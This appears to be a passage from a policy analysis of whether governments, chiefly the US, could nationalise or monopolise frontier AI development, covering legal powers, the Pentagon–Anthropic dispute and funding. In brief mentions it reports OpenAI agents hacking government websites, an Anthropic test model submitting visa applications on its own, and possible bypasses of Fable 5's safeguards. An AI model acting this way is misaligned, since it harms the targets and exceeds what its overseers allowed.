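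Export controls on AI at first applied mainly to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded this rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the underlying legal authority (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

The Commerce Department used that authority in June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single firm immediately and without public consultation. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it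 shut both models down for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). S&P Global reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress the letter had not required review by other agencies.

The letter's legality depends on what counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from its outputs and from access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some outputs might qualify if they contain information needed to develop other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Remote access is the weakest basis, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security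 Act, which would extend the controls to remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also sceptical. The regulations treat technology as released when a foreigner obtains something that reveals it, such as source code, and potential access is not enough. The government could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The letter applied to foreigners everywhere, yet it also cited a provision on military intelligence users in particular countries. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

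Export controls can close a model in practice, but they cannot make the state the only developer. Even under the strictest version of these rules, a company with only American staff and customers could keep training models. Few frontier companies could easily work that way, because many of their researchers are foreign. A lasting control on weights would let officials decide, licence by licence, which foreign researchers could work on a model, which could give the government more influence over a company than its power over foreign sales does.

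### Emergency economic powers, secrecy orders and compulsory purchase

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It is the basis of most American sanctions. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so the government might use this law to stop a foreign customer from using a model. But the law applies to property and transactions in which there is a foreign interest, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas for American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, Legion Legaltech has argued that Fable and its outputs qualify.

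Patent secrecy orders, like the one that briefly silenced George Davida in 1978, have an even narrower reach, because an AI company can avoid them by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an order lasts a year, the government can renew it repeatedly, and the applicant can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders are in force, some on inventions the government did not fund. Another statute lets the government use any patented invention without permission, leaving the owner to sue for payment, but it does not cover trade secrets such as model weights.

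Compulsory purchase would give the state ownership of an AI developer. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, normally the market price. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to regulators, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. A frontier developer would be very expensive. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in exchange for only part of the company. Congress would have to authorise the purchase and provide the money.

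Banning private frontier training might cost the government much less than buying out the companies. In 1887 the Supreme Court decided that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. Congress could argue that a ban on private frontier training is a similar safety rule. The comparison would be weaker if the government then used the companies' weights and data centres itself, since Kansas did not take over the brewery and run it.

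### The steel seizure case

A president could instead order officials to take over a laboratory. In April 1952, when a strike threatened steel supplies during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the order needed a basis in the constitution or an act of Congress and had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving the government a power of seizure in labour disputes and had decided against it.

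Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is strongest when he acts with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but his administration considered the procedure too slow and did not use it. That power lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). An older mobilisation law still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses military orders, but only in wartime or when war is imminent, and its wording concerns manufacturing. Outside a war, a president who seized a frontier laboratory would probably have less legal support than Truman had when he lost in the Supreme Court.

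jhallard's essay is expressly not a legal analysis, but it contains a reasonable objection to relying on the statute book: when the stakes are high enough, a determined government can change the rules. Congress can certainly change them. *Youngstown* matters because it makes the president go to Congress first, even during a war.

### Protection for research and code

The First Amendment protects scientific papers and probably source code, as the Bernstein litigation over encryption suggested. A law against training models above a certain size would have a fair chance in court because it would mainly regulate an activity, but a law against explaining how to train them would probably fail as a prior restraint. Model weights can be published like text, but people use them to run a model rather than to read, so they fall somewhere between speech and activity.

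University research has an additional protection in National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government has to classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before they award a grant. Agencies can restrict unclassified fundamental research only as a statute provides.

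The directive would make it awkward to tell professors that their unclassified AI research was too dangerous to publish. But it is a presidential policy that any president can replace, and it does not protect companies' proprietary work. It also does not require agencies to fund anything, so officials could suspend AI grants, as they did with virus research, without classifying any papers.

### A Restricted Data rule for AI

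Officials cannot currently classify a private company's AI research. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it excludes basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. The main exception is the Restricted Data rules, which apply to private work from the moment it exists but cover only nuclear information. If a model produced a new design for a hydrogen bomb, the design would arguably be Restricted Data, but the model's weights and training methods would not be.

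Congress could write a similar rule for AI. It might restrict access to the weights of models trained above a set level of compute, and to unpublished methods for training them, to people with security clearances. Anyone who trained such a model without permission would have created a secret they had no right to possess, so a rule about information would give the government a monopoly on development.

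The closest test of the nuclear version came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article, based on public sources and interviews, on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, but about six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government abandoned the case. So one trial judge has accepted the rule for the most destructive type of weapon, but no higher court has ruled on it.

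A secrecy rule for AI would be easier to defend if it covered model weights rather than ideas. Companies already keep their best weights secret, so the rule would suppress little public discussion, although companies could demand compensation if the government took the weights for itself. Trying to make the general theory of training secret would probably fail, both in court and in practice, because the theory is already public.

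Congress could also create a monopoly without a secrecy rule, by using its broad power to regulate economic activity. In 2005 the Supreme Court let it prohibit people, under that power, from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act barred anyone without federal authorisation from producing fissionable material. A new statute could do the same for training models above a certain size, and leave scientists free to publish. This would be the simplest legal route, and probably the safest in court.

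### The bills that mention nationalisation

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

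One of the programme's duties would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within a year. The bill would not nationalise any company or authorise anyone to do it, so a later Congress would have to pass another law first. The bill's ban on deploying untested models would change the industry much sooner.

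Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included the same kind of evaluation programme, which also mentions nationalisation, in a 2026 discussion draft of a much broader federal AI law. Senators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Neither proposal has become law, and pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

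### What the president could do without Congress

| Rung of control | President alone | New statute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on training runs and safety tests | Compulsory testing before release |
| Conditional permission | Licences for some foreign access, especially to weights | Licences to train or release a model within the country |
| Operational integration | Contracts, priority orders and perhaps new terms of supply | Forced retraining, in all likelihood |
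| Ownership | Stakes that companies agree to sell, within existing budgets | Compulsory purchase outside wartime |
| Exclusive authorisation | At most a temporary allocation of chips in an emergency | A lasting ban on other developers |

The left-hand column assumes that Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. A president can also get more from companies than the law allows, because they may prefer to give in. Rozenshtein makes this point about Hegseth, who did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. A company can ask for a court order within days, but it risks losing contracts and investors in the meantime. Such pressure works on a handful of large firms that sell to the government. It is much less suited to a monopoly, which has to bind every developer in the country, including those unknown to officials.

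A monopoly statute would need wide support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Democrats therefore could not pass such a statute without Republican votes, and in most circumstances they would also need President Trump's signature.

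China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. Besides the registration rules for models, intelligence law requires organisations to assist the security services, and mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property with compensation. Beijing also controls technology exports, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it could restrict future generations of Chinese models. The constitution protects private property and requires compensation for expropriation, but a Chinese court is unlikely to return a seized laboratory to its owners, as the US Supreme Court did with the steel mills. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so it could pass a law making the state the only authorised developer, or instruct the companies first and pass the law afterwards.

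## How far have governments moved toward control of frontier AI?

Since 2023 the US government has gained early access to the leading companies' models, forced two of those models offline for 18 days and barred one company from military work. It has not bought a stake in a frontier developer or forbidden anyone to train a model. China's government steers its AI companies much more closely, but it has also left them privately owned.

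### Reporting rules and their repeal

The US government began with the lowest level of control, visibility, when President Biden ordered developers to report to it in October 2023. The Commerce Department began turning the order into a permanent rule but had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left developers with no general federal duty to tell officials about a new model.

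Officials still saw new models because the companies agreed to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in 2026. The Commerce Department published a web page about the new arrangements but soon took it down. The Cairo Review interprets the removal as a sign that the administration was unsettled about how to handle models as capable as Mythos.

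### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's worst dispute with an AI company grew out of a contract that both sides had signed willingly. Dean Ball gave this account of it on the podcast EconTalk in March 2026. In the summer of 2024, Biden's Defense Department agreed with Anthropic to use Claude for classified work, such as analysing intelligence, and accepted limits on how it could use the model. A year later the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept similar limits. That autumn Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, reviewed the contract and decided that the military needed Claude for "all lawful use". Anthropic gave up many of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, or weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved.

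The phrase "all lawful use" mattered because American law permits a great deal. For example, officials can often lawfully buy the location data that phone apps collect, since the law does not count commercially available data as surveillance. Until recently the government had too few analysts to study more than a small number of people this way, but an AI model could do it for millions. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up, and Ball agrees. The podcast's host, Russ Roberts, presented the department's view that it is responsible for keeping Americans safe and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations it may carry out. Both arguments are reasonable, and Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding what officials may do with purchased data.

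The department reached an agreement in principle with OpenAI, which planned to rely on technical safeguards instead of contractual red lines. But Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems, according to Ball, so the military could not easily do without it. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had typically reserved for companies from hostile countries, and to bar military contractors from doing any business with it.

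On 3 March Hegseth applied the label under two separate statutes, but the ban that followed was narrower than he had threatened. Contractors such as Microsoft could still use Claude, except in their work for the department. Ball pointed out that even this distinction is unclear, because the department buys Windows.

Anthropic challenged two designations in separate courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

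The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the basis of the designation that survived, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided that the act required no hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could by itself constrain military operations. The dissenting judge thought the act did require malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic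 had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive on the same facts. The California judge found that he had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington found that he had acted because contract talks had failed.

Lawyers for other contractors worry about the broad reading. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it cuts off customers who do not pay. Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds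 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse. The designation stays in force unless a court or the department lifts it.

This dispute belongs at the level of operational integration, where the state depends on a company's product and tries to dictate the terms. The government gained a strong sanction against its suppliers, but it can only refuse to buy from them, so Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Hegseth also pushed out one of the best developers, when a government building a monopoly would try to bring them in. His department was inconsistent, too. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Mythos in June, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency.

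### Mythos, early access and Fable 5

Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos from the public. It gave the model to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the government defend against the risks. No official had ordered any of this, so the restricted release was not a move by the state toward control. But it showed officials how a controlled release could work and gave them a reason to want a say in the next one. According to the Cairo Review, it was also the main reason a dialogue on frontier models came up at the US–Chinese summit in Beijing in mid-May.

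By then the White House had drafted an order on early access to new models. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a milder version without a ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft asked companies for access 90 days before release, while the final order asks for 30.

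The order covers models that pass a threshold for hacking ability. A company with such a model can hand it to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to the public. Officials then test it against classified benchmarks and promise to keep the company's information confidential. Some operators of critical infrastructure can also get limited early access. Companies may decline to take part, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that the order expressly bars interpreting it as a licensing or clearance requirement.

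Trump's order is voluntary, but for companies that take part it is more intrusive than Biden's compulsory one, because it gives officials access to the model. Biden's order mostly gave them reports on tests that the companies had run themselves. Companies may also find it hard to refuse, even though the order lets them. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and constant consultation before a major launch. They had also just seen the Pentagon blacklist a supplier over contract terms.

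The limits of the voluntary approach became clear within three weeks. Fable 5 was the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly warned officials that users might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The government told Anthropic that it believed such a method existed, but gave no evidence or specifics. It imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to shut down both models for everyone.

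This was conditional permission on the ladder, and the strongest American use of it on record. Officials overrode a developer's judgement that its model was ready for release, less than a month after the president had signed an order that disclaimed licensing. The Cairo Review expects confusion over who may delay or restrict a model to strengthen the case for mandatory reporting and formal review. It also expects cloud companies to act partly as regulators, since they can see how customers use a model and can alert the government. Amazon would have a conflict of interest in that role because it hosts Anthropic, invests in it and also develops its own models.

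### Proposals for public stakes

Three days after signing the early access order, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) linked this to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares. In early July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) put the reported size of the donation under discussion at 5% of the company.

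Under Sam Altman's version of the plan, six companies, including Google, Nvidia and Anthropic, would each give the government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of them each year while share prices rose 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund and consider this far too little revenue. A 5% holding would also give the government little say over what a company built, unless the shares carried special rights. Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% stake with votes and board seats is the only prominent one that would give the state real power inside the companies, and Congress has not passed it.

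In the autumn, Trump was still noncommittal about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, telling TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such an investment. The likely model is Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and took no board seat. OpenAI has reportedly sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times the price of the Intel stake.

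The Trump administration has been buying stakes in companies in other industries. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or announced a stake, but 22 of those deals had not been completed as of November. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that does not include AI developers.

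The government may take a stake in Nvidia next. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a report from 1 December that Trump was considering an investment in the chipmaker. A week earlier, he had said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. A stake would make the government part-owner of the main supplier to every American frontier developer. The government would profit when those companies bought more chips, which would give it a reason to want many of them in business.

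### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch at the White House on 29 September, and six of them signed a one-page accord with Trump. The six were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. The accord recommends four layers of oversight. A company would set up controls on its models during training and use, an internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would check again, and a committee of the company's board would read both sets of findings.

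Officials receive none of these findings, so the accord does not reach even the level of visibility. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies had already taken or promised some of its measures, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The accord was nevertheless a change of position for this administration. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as a hoax. But OpenAI's agents had carried out a series of hacks, an election was five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who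 backed stricter rules. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify" its steps into law over time.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The task force he announced on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, takes its name from the new term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Emil Michael, whose objections to Anthropic's contract had started the Pentagon dispute, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

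The appointment of US intelligence chief Jay Clayton as Trump's AI czar suggests that the White House now sees AI partly as a matter of national security. But Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a task force chartered to leave industry as the main manager of risk and to recommend improvements under powers the government already has. Clayton himself said that "the risk of not being first is high."

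The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The task force discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and failed safeguards. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

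Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections, but they did not announce a penalty. If the reporting system turns out to be compulsory, the government will regain some of the visibility that Trump gave up in January 2025, but into incidents instead of training runs. If it stays voluntary, companies will still know that one of the officials asking for reports works for a department that has already blacklisted an AI supplier.

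The Justice Department has since created a task force of its own to coordinate AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. The task force is also supposed to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors will therefore mostly protect American companies' technology from others.

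### What the new Congress may do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and some of their likely bills would increase government control over frontier AI. Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, expects the easiest successes to come from measures already popular in both parties, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress, and "kill switches". Lawmakers could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills.

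Wiblin's most far-reaching example is a security rule. He thinks China may be stealing model weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to prevent this before they train more powerful models. The rule would be a form of conditional permission, because a company with poor security would have to stop training such models. It would also cover every frontier developer, unlike the June restriction on Anthropic.

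Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Based on the election results, an override would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and dozens in the House, even if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin thinks that would be hard to achieve at the present level of concern, unless the sponsors weaken a bill until it does little. Almost 80% of Republicans among the public want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so the political situation could change. But every measure on Wiblin's list is based on the assumption that private companies will keep building the models.

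### How China steers its AI companies

The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach to its AI companies steering, and traces it through several channels.

The Chinese government exerts much of its influence over AI through computing power. The commission that supervises China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in data centres and support open-source AI. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services, and for a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct it where it is wanted. A private laboratory that rents machines from a state-owned company presumably knows that its access depends on good relations with officials.

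The state is also a very large customer. Its "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI across industry, services, science and government, and companies that want this business have to meet the state's standards and pass its evaluations. Model registration rules, cybersecurity reviews and data laws give officials further chances to intervene before or after a release. Where these do not apply, officials can use administrative guidance or party channels to tell a company what they want without issuing a formal order.

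China's official doctrine is friendlier to private business than outsiders often assume. The Communist Party is committed to supporting both the state and private sectors, and a 2025 law reaffirmed this. The party wants "self-reliant and controllable" technology, which means technology that the state can govern and that reduces dependence on foreigners. Private companies can supply this too. Policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. The Cairo Review interprets this as a sign that Beijing knows the damage a takeover could do.

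American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon use American frontier models, while the Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry. China's secrecy makes that lack of evidence less informative, but it still suggests that the United States has gone further in integrating companies' models into government operations, while China has gone further in making companies' work conditional on government permission.

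The Cairo Review expects that, even in a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would resort to formal nationalisation only if tighter controls had failed or one company had become both central and unmanageable. It sees a more immediate danger that Beijing will keep adding requirements until China's best engineers leave or stop taking risks.

### India and the Gulf states

India's government mostly acts as a sponsor. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, offers subsidised computing to companies and researchers, and chose Sarvam and others to build Indian models. The government has reportedly considered taking a small stake in Sarvam, but its policy is to help more developers get started.

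The Gulf states have gone further toward owning AI developers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025, and a research institute belonging to the government of Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon family of models. But these governments entered the field to diversify economies that depend on oil, and they have invited foreign AI companies in. The Abu Dhabi institute has also published the weights of many of its models rather than keeping them for the state.

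### Where the ladder stands in December 2026

| American event | Rung | Compulsory? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, 2023 | Visibility | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Operational integration | Yes | One struck down, one in force |
| Restricted release of Mythos | None; Anthropic's own decision | No | The government became a user |
| Early access order, June 2026 | Visibility | No | In force |
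| Restriction on Fable 5, June 2026 | Conditional permission | Yes | Shutdown ended after 18 days |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Ownership | Only in Sanders's plan | Still under discussion |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | No | Companies police themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Visibility | Unclear | Report due in February 2027 |

There is a good case that government control is growing. Since the start of 2026, the US government has for the first time held back a frontier model that its developer wanted to sell, and an appeals court has become the first court to let it blacklist an American AI company for insisting on limits to military use. Through the early access channel, officials now take part in launch preparations, and the companies cannot easily remove them. The Cairo Review argues that every dispute of this kind exposes a gap in the government's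 authority, which officials then want to fill.

The case against a move toward monopoly is that the US government has gained influence over particular companies while giving up general rules. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, the only compulsory measure that applied to all large developers. Both compulsory measures of 2026 targeted only Anthropic, whereas a monopoly would have to bind every developer. The dispute with Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a reason to want several suppliers.

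The record also fits poorly with the theory that fear leads to state control. Hegseth's designation was the harshest action of the year, and he made it because Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its model and the military did not. The restriction on Fable 5 did come from concern that the model was dangerous, but it was brief. In September, when OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites and public alarm was at its height, the president asked the companies to police themselves.

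Aschenbrenner would reply that governments ignore a threat until a shock forces them to act, and that the hacks of 2026 were too small to count as one. He may be right, because nothing in these years killed large numbers of people or crippled a country's infrastructure. The events are better evidence of how Washington behaves when it is worried than of how it would behave after a catastrophe. Even so, the administration did not use the hacks to ask Congress for new powers, which it could have done if it wanted to become the only developer.

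## Could a state build frontier AI itself and stop everyone else?

To run a monopoly, a state would have to build AI as capable as the companies' AI and stop everyone else from building it. The US government could probably afford to build it, although it might lose the people who know how. It could also stop the largest private training runs today, because they need huge numbers of scarce chips. That control would weaken over time, since developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

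### Whether a government could pay for it

In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast about $650 billion in capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and their equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Silicon Canals puts their later plans at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, including weapons.

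The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were also smaller. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* cites Reuters figures, in today's money, of about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. The four companies spend the cost of a Manhattan Project about every three weeks, at the rate they forecast in February. Shares of GDP make a fairer comparison, because the American economy was much smaller then. Each project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, while the companies' $650 billion is about 2% of GDP today. Some of that money goes to foreign data centres and ordinary cloud computing, so the true figure for American AI is lower.

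A state project is more affordable than these totals make it look, because the state would only have to match one leading developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. A project on the scale of Apollo, at 0.4% of today's GDP, would have about $130 billion a year. Even the $46 billion the Pentagon has requested for its own AI infrastructure would cover a year of spending at Anthropic's rate.

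A government would find it harder to sustain a frontier AI project than to start one. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A state project that began at $40 billion and grew at the same rate would need $160 billion in its second year and $640 billion in its third. Companies can attempt such growth because investors and customers pay for it, but the US government would have to ask Congress for the money. Without domestic competitors, it could choose to go more slowly, unless it was worried about foreign ones.

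*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sets out a framework of possible futures according to who pays for training, to help governments and companies decide when each kind of funding makes sense. It describes a disagreement over whether private investors can raise enough, or whether governments should coordinate national and global resources to gain the economic benefits and the advantage of being first. Company budgets have grown enormously since the paper appeared in June 2025, which supports the case for private funding so far. Public funding would become more important if investors lost confidence before AI paid for itself.

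A government could also use the companies as contractors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked forecasters how a US government-led project might obtain a very advanced level of AI. In its report, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, they gave a 14% chance to a government-led consortium, 9% to a single private contractor, and 4% each to a government laboratory and a nationalised company. These are opinions about an event without close precedents, but they are consistent with the history of large American military projects.

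Most other governments could not afford to compete alone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and they think small and middle powers cannot train models at the leaders' pace. However, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a partnership of such countries could produce frontier models.

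Any state can spend less by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that a government holding the weights does not depend on a supplier's policies or finances. Downloading is a good way to get a capable model that nobody else can switch off, but it does not give the government a lead, because everyone else can download the same model.

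### Whether the staff would stay

A government that took over a laboratory could seize its data centres, datasets and weights, but jhallard argues that it could not seize the staff's *tacit knowledge*. This is unwritten experience and judgement, such as knowing which small experiment will still work at a larger scale, or why a training run has gone wrong. It is hard to replace with money. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 its models were still behind the best.

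jhallard imagines what would happen if the government forced one company to retrain its model. Employees would first stop working late and start writing documents to protect themselves, so the work would take twice as long. Then three or four essential people would leave within about a month, probably safety researchers with strong convictions and enough money not to need the job. Their departure would force the company to reorganise, investors would start to worry about political risk, and the company would struggle to pay for the computing it had ordered. The government would rescue it in return for board seats and more classified work, and would end up controlling a company that had fallen behind.

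Every step goes wrong in this story, but Anthropic has fared better in reality. In May 2026, a few months after Hegseth threatened and then blacklisted the company, investors put $65 billion into it. But Hegseth never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude or replaced its managers, so the company's success is weak evidence of how its staff would react to a real takeover.

jhallard's researchers can also leave for another American laboratory, and a complete monopoly would remove that option. They would have to join the state project, change fields or go abroad. Some people who would have moved to a competitor would probably stay. Foreign researchers could leave most easily, and the government might exclude many of them anyway by requiring security clearances. It would also have trouble recruiting replacements from other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing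 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

The state could lose useful data as well as staff. Companies learn from how millions of customers use their models and train on some of that feedback. A secret project with only government users would have much less of it. The state could buy data or keep the commercial products running, but keeping them would mean managing a very large consumer business.

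Automation could make a takeover easier. jhallard suggests that a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure, while one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. A patient government might therefore gain control by waiting. There is some evidence of this shift. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is one software project, and writing code is only part of research, but the argument that staff would walk out is probably weaker than when jhallard wrote it, and should keep weakening.

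### Where a government could control development

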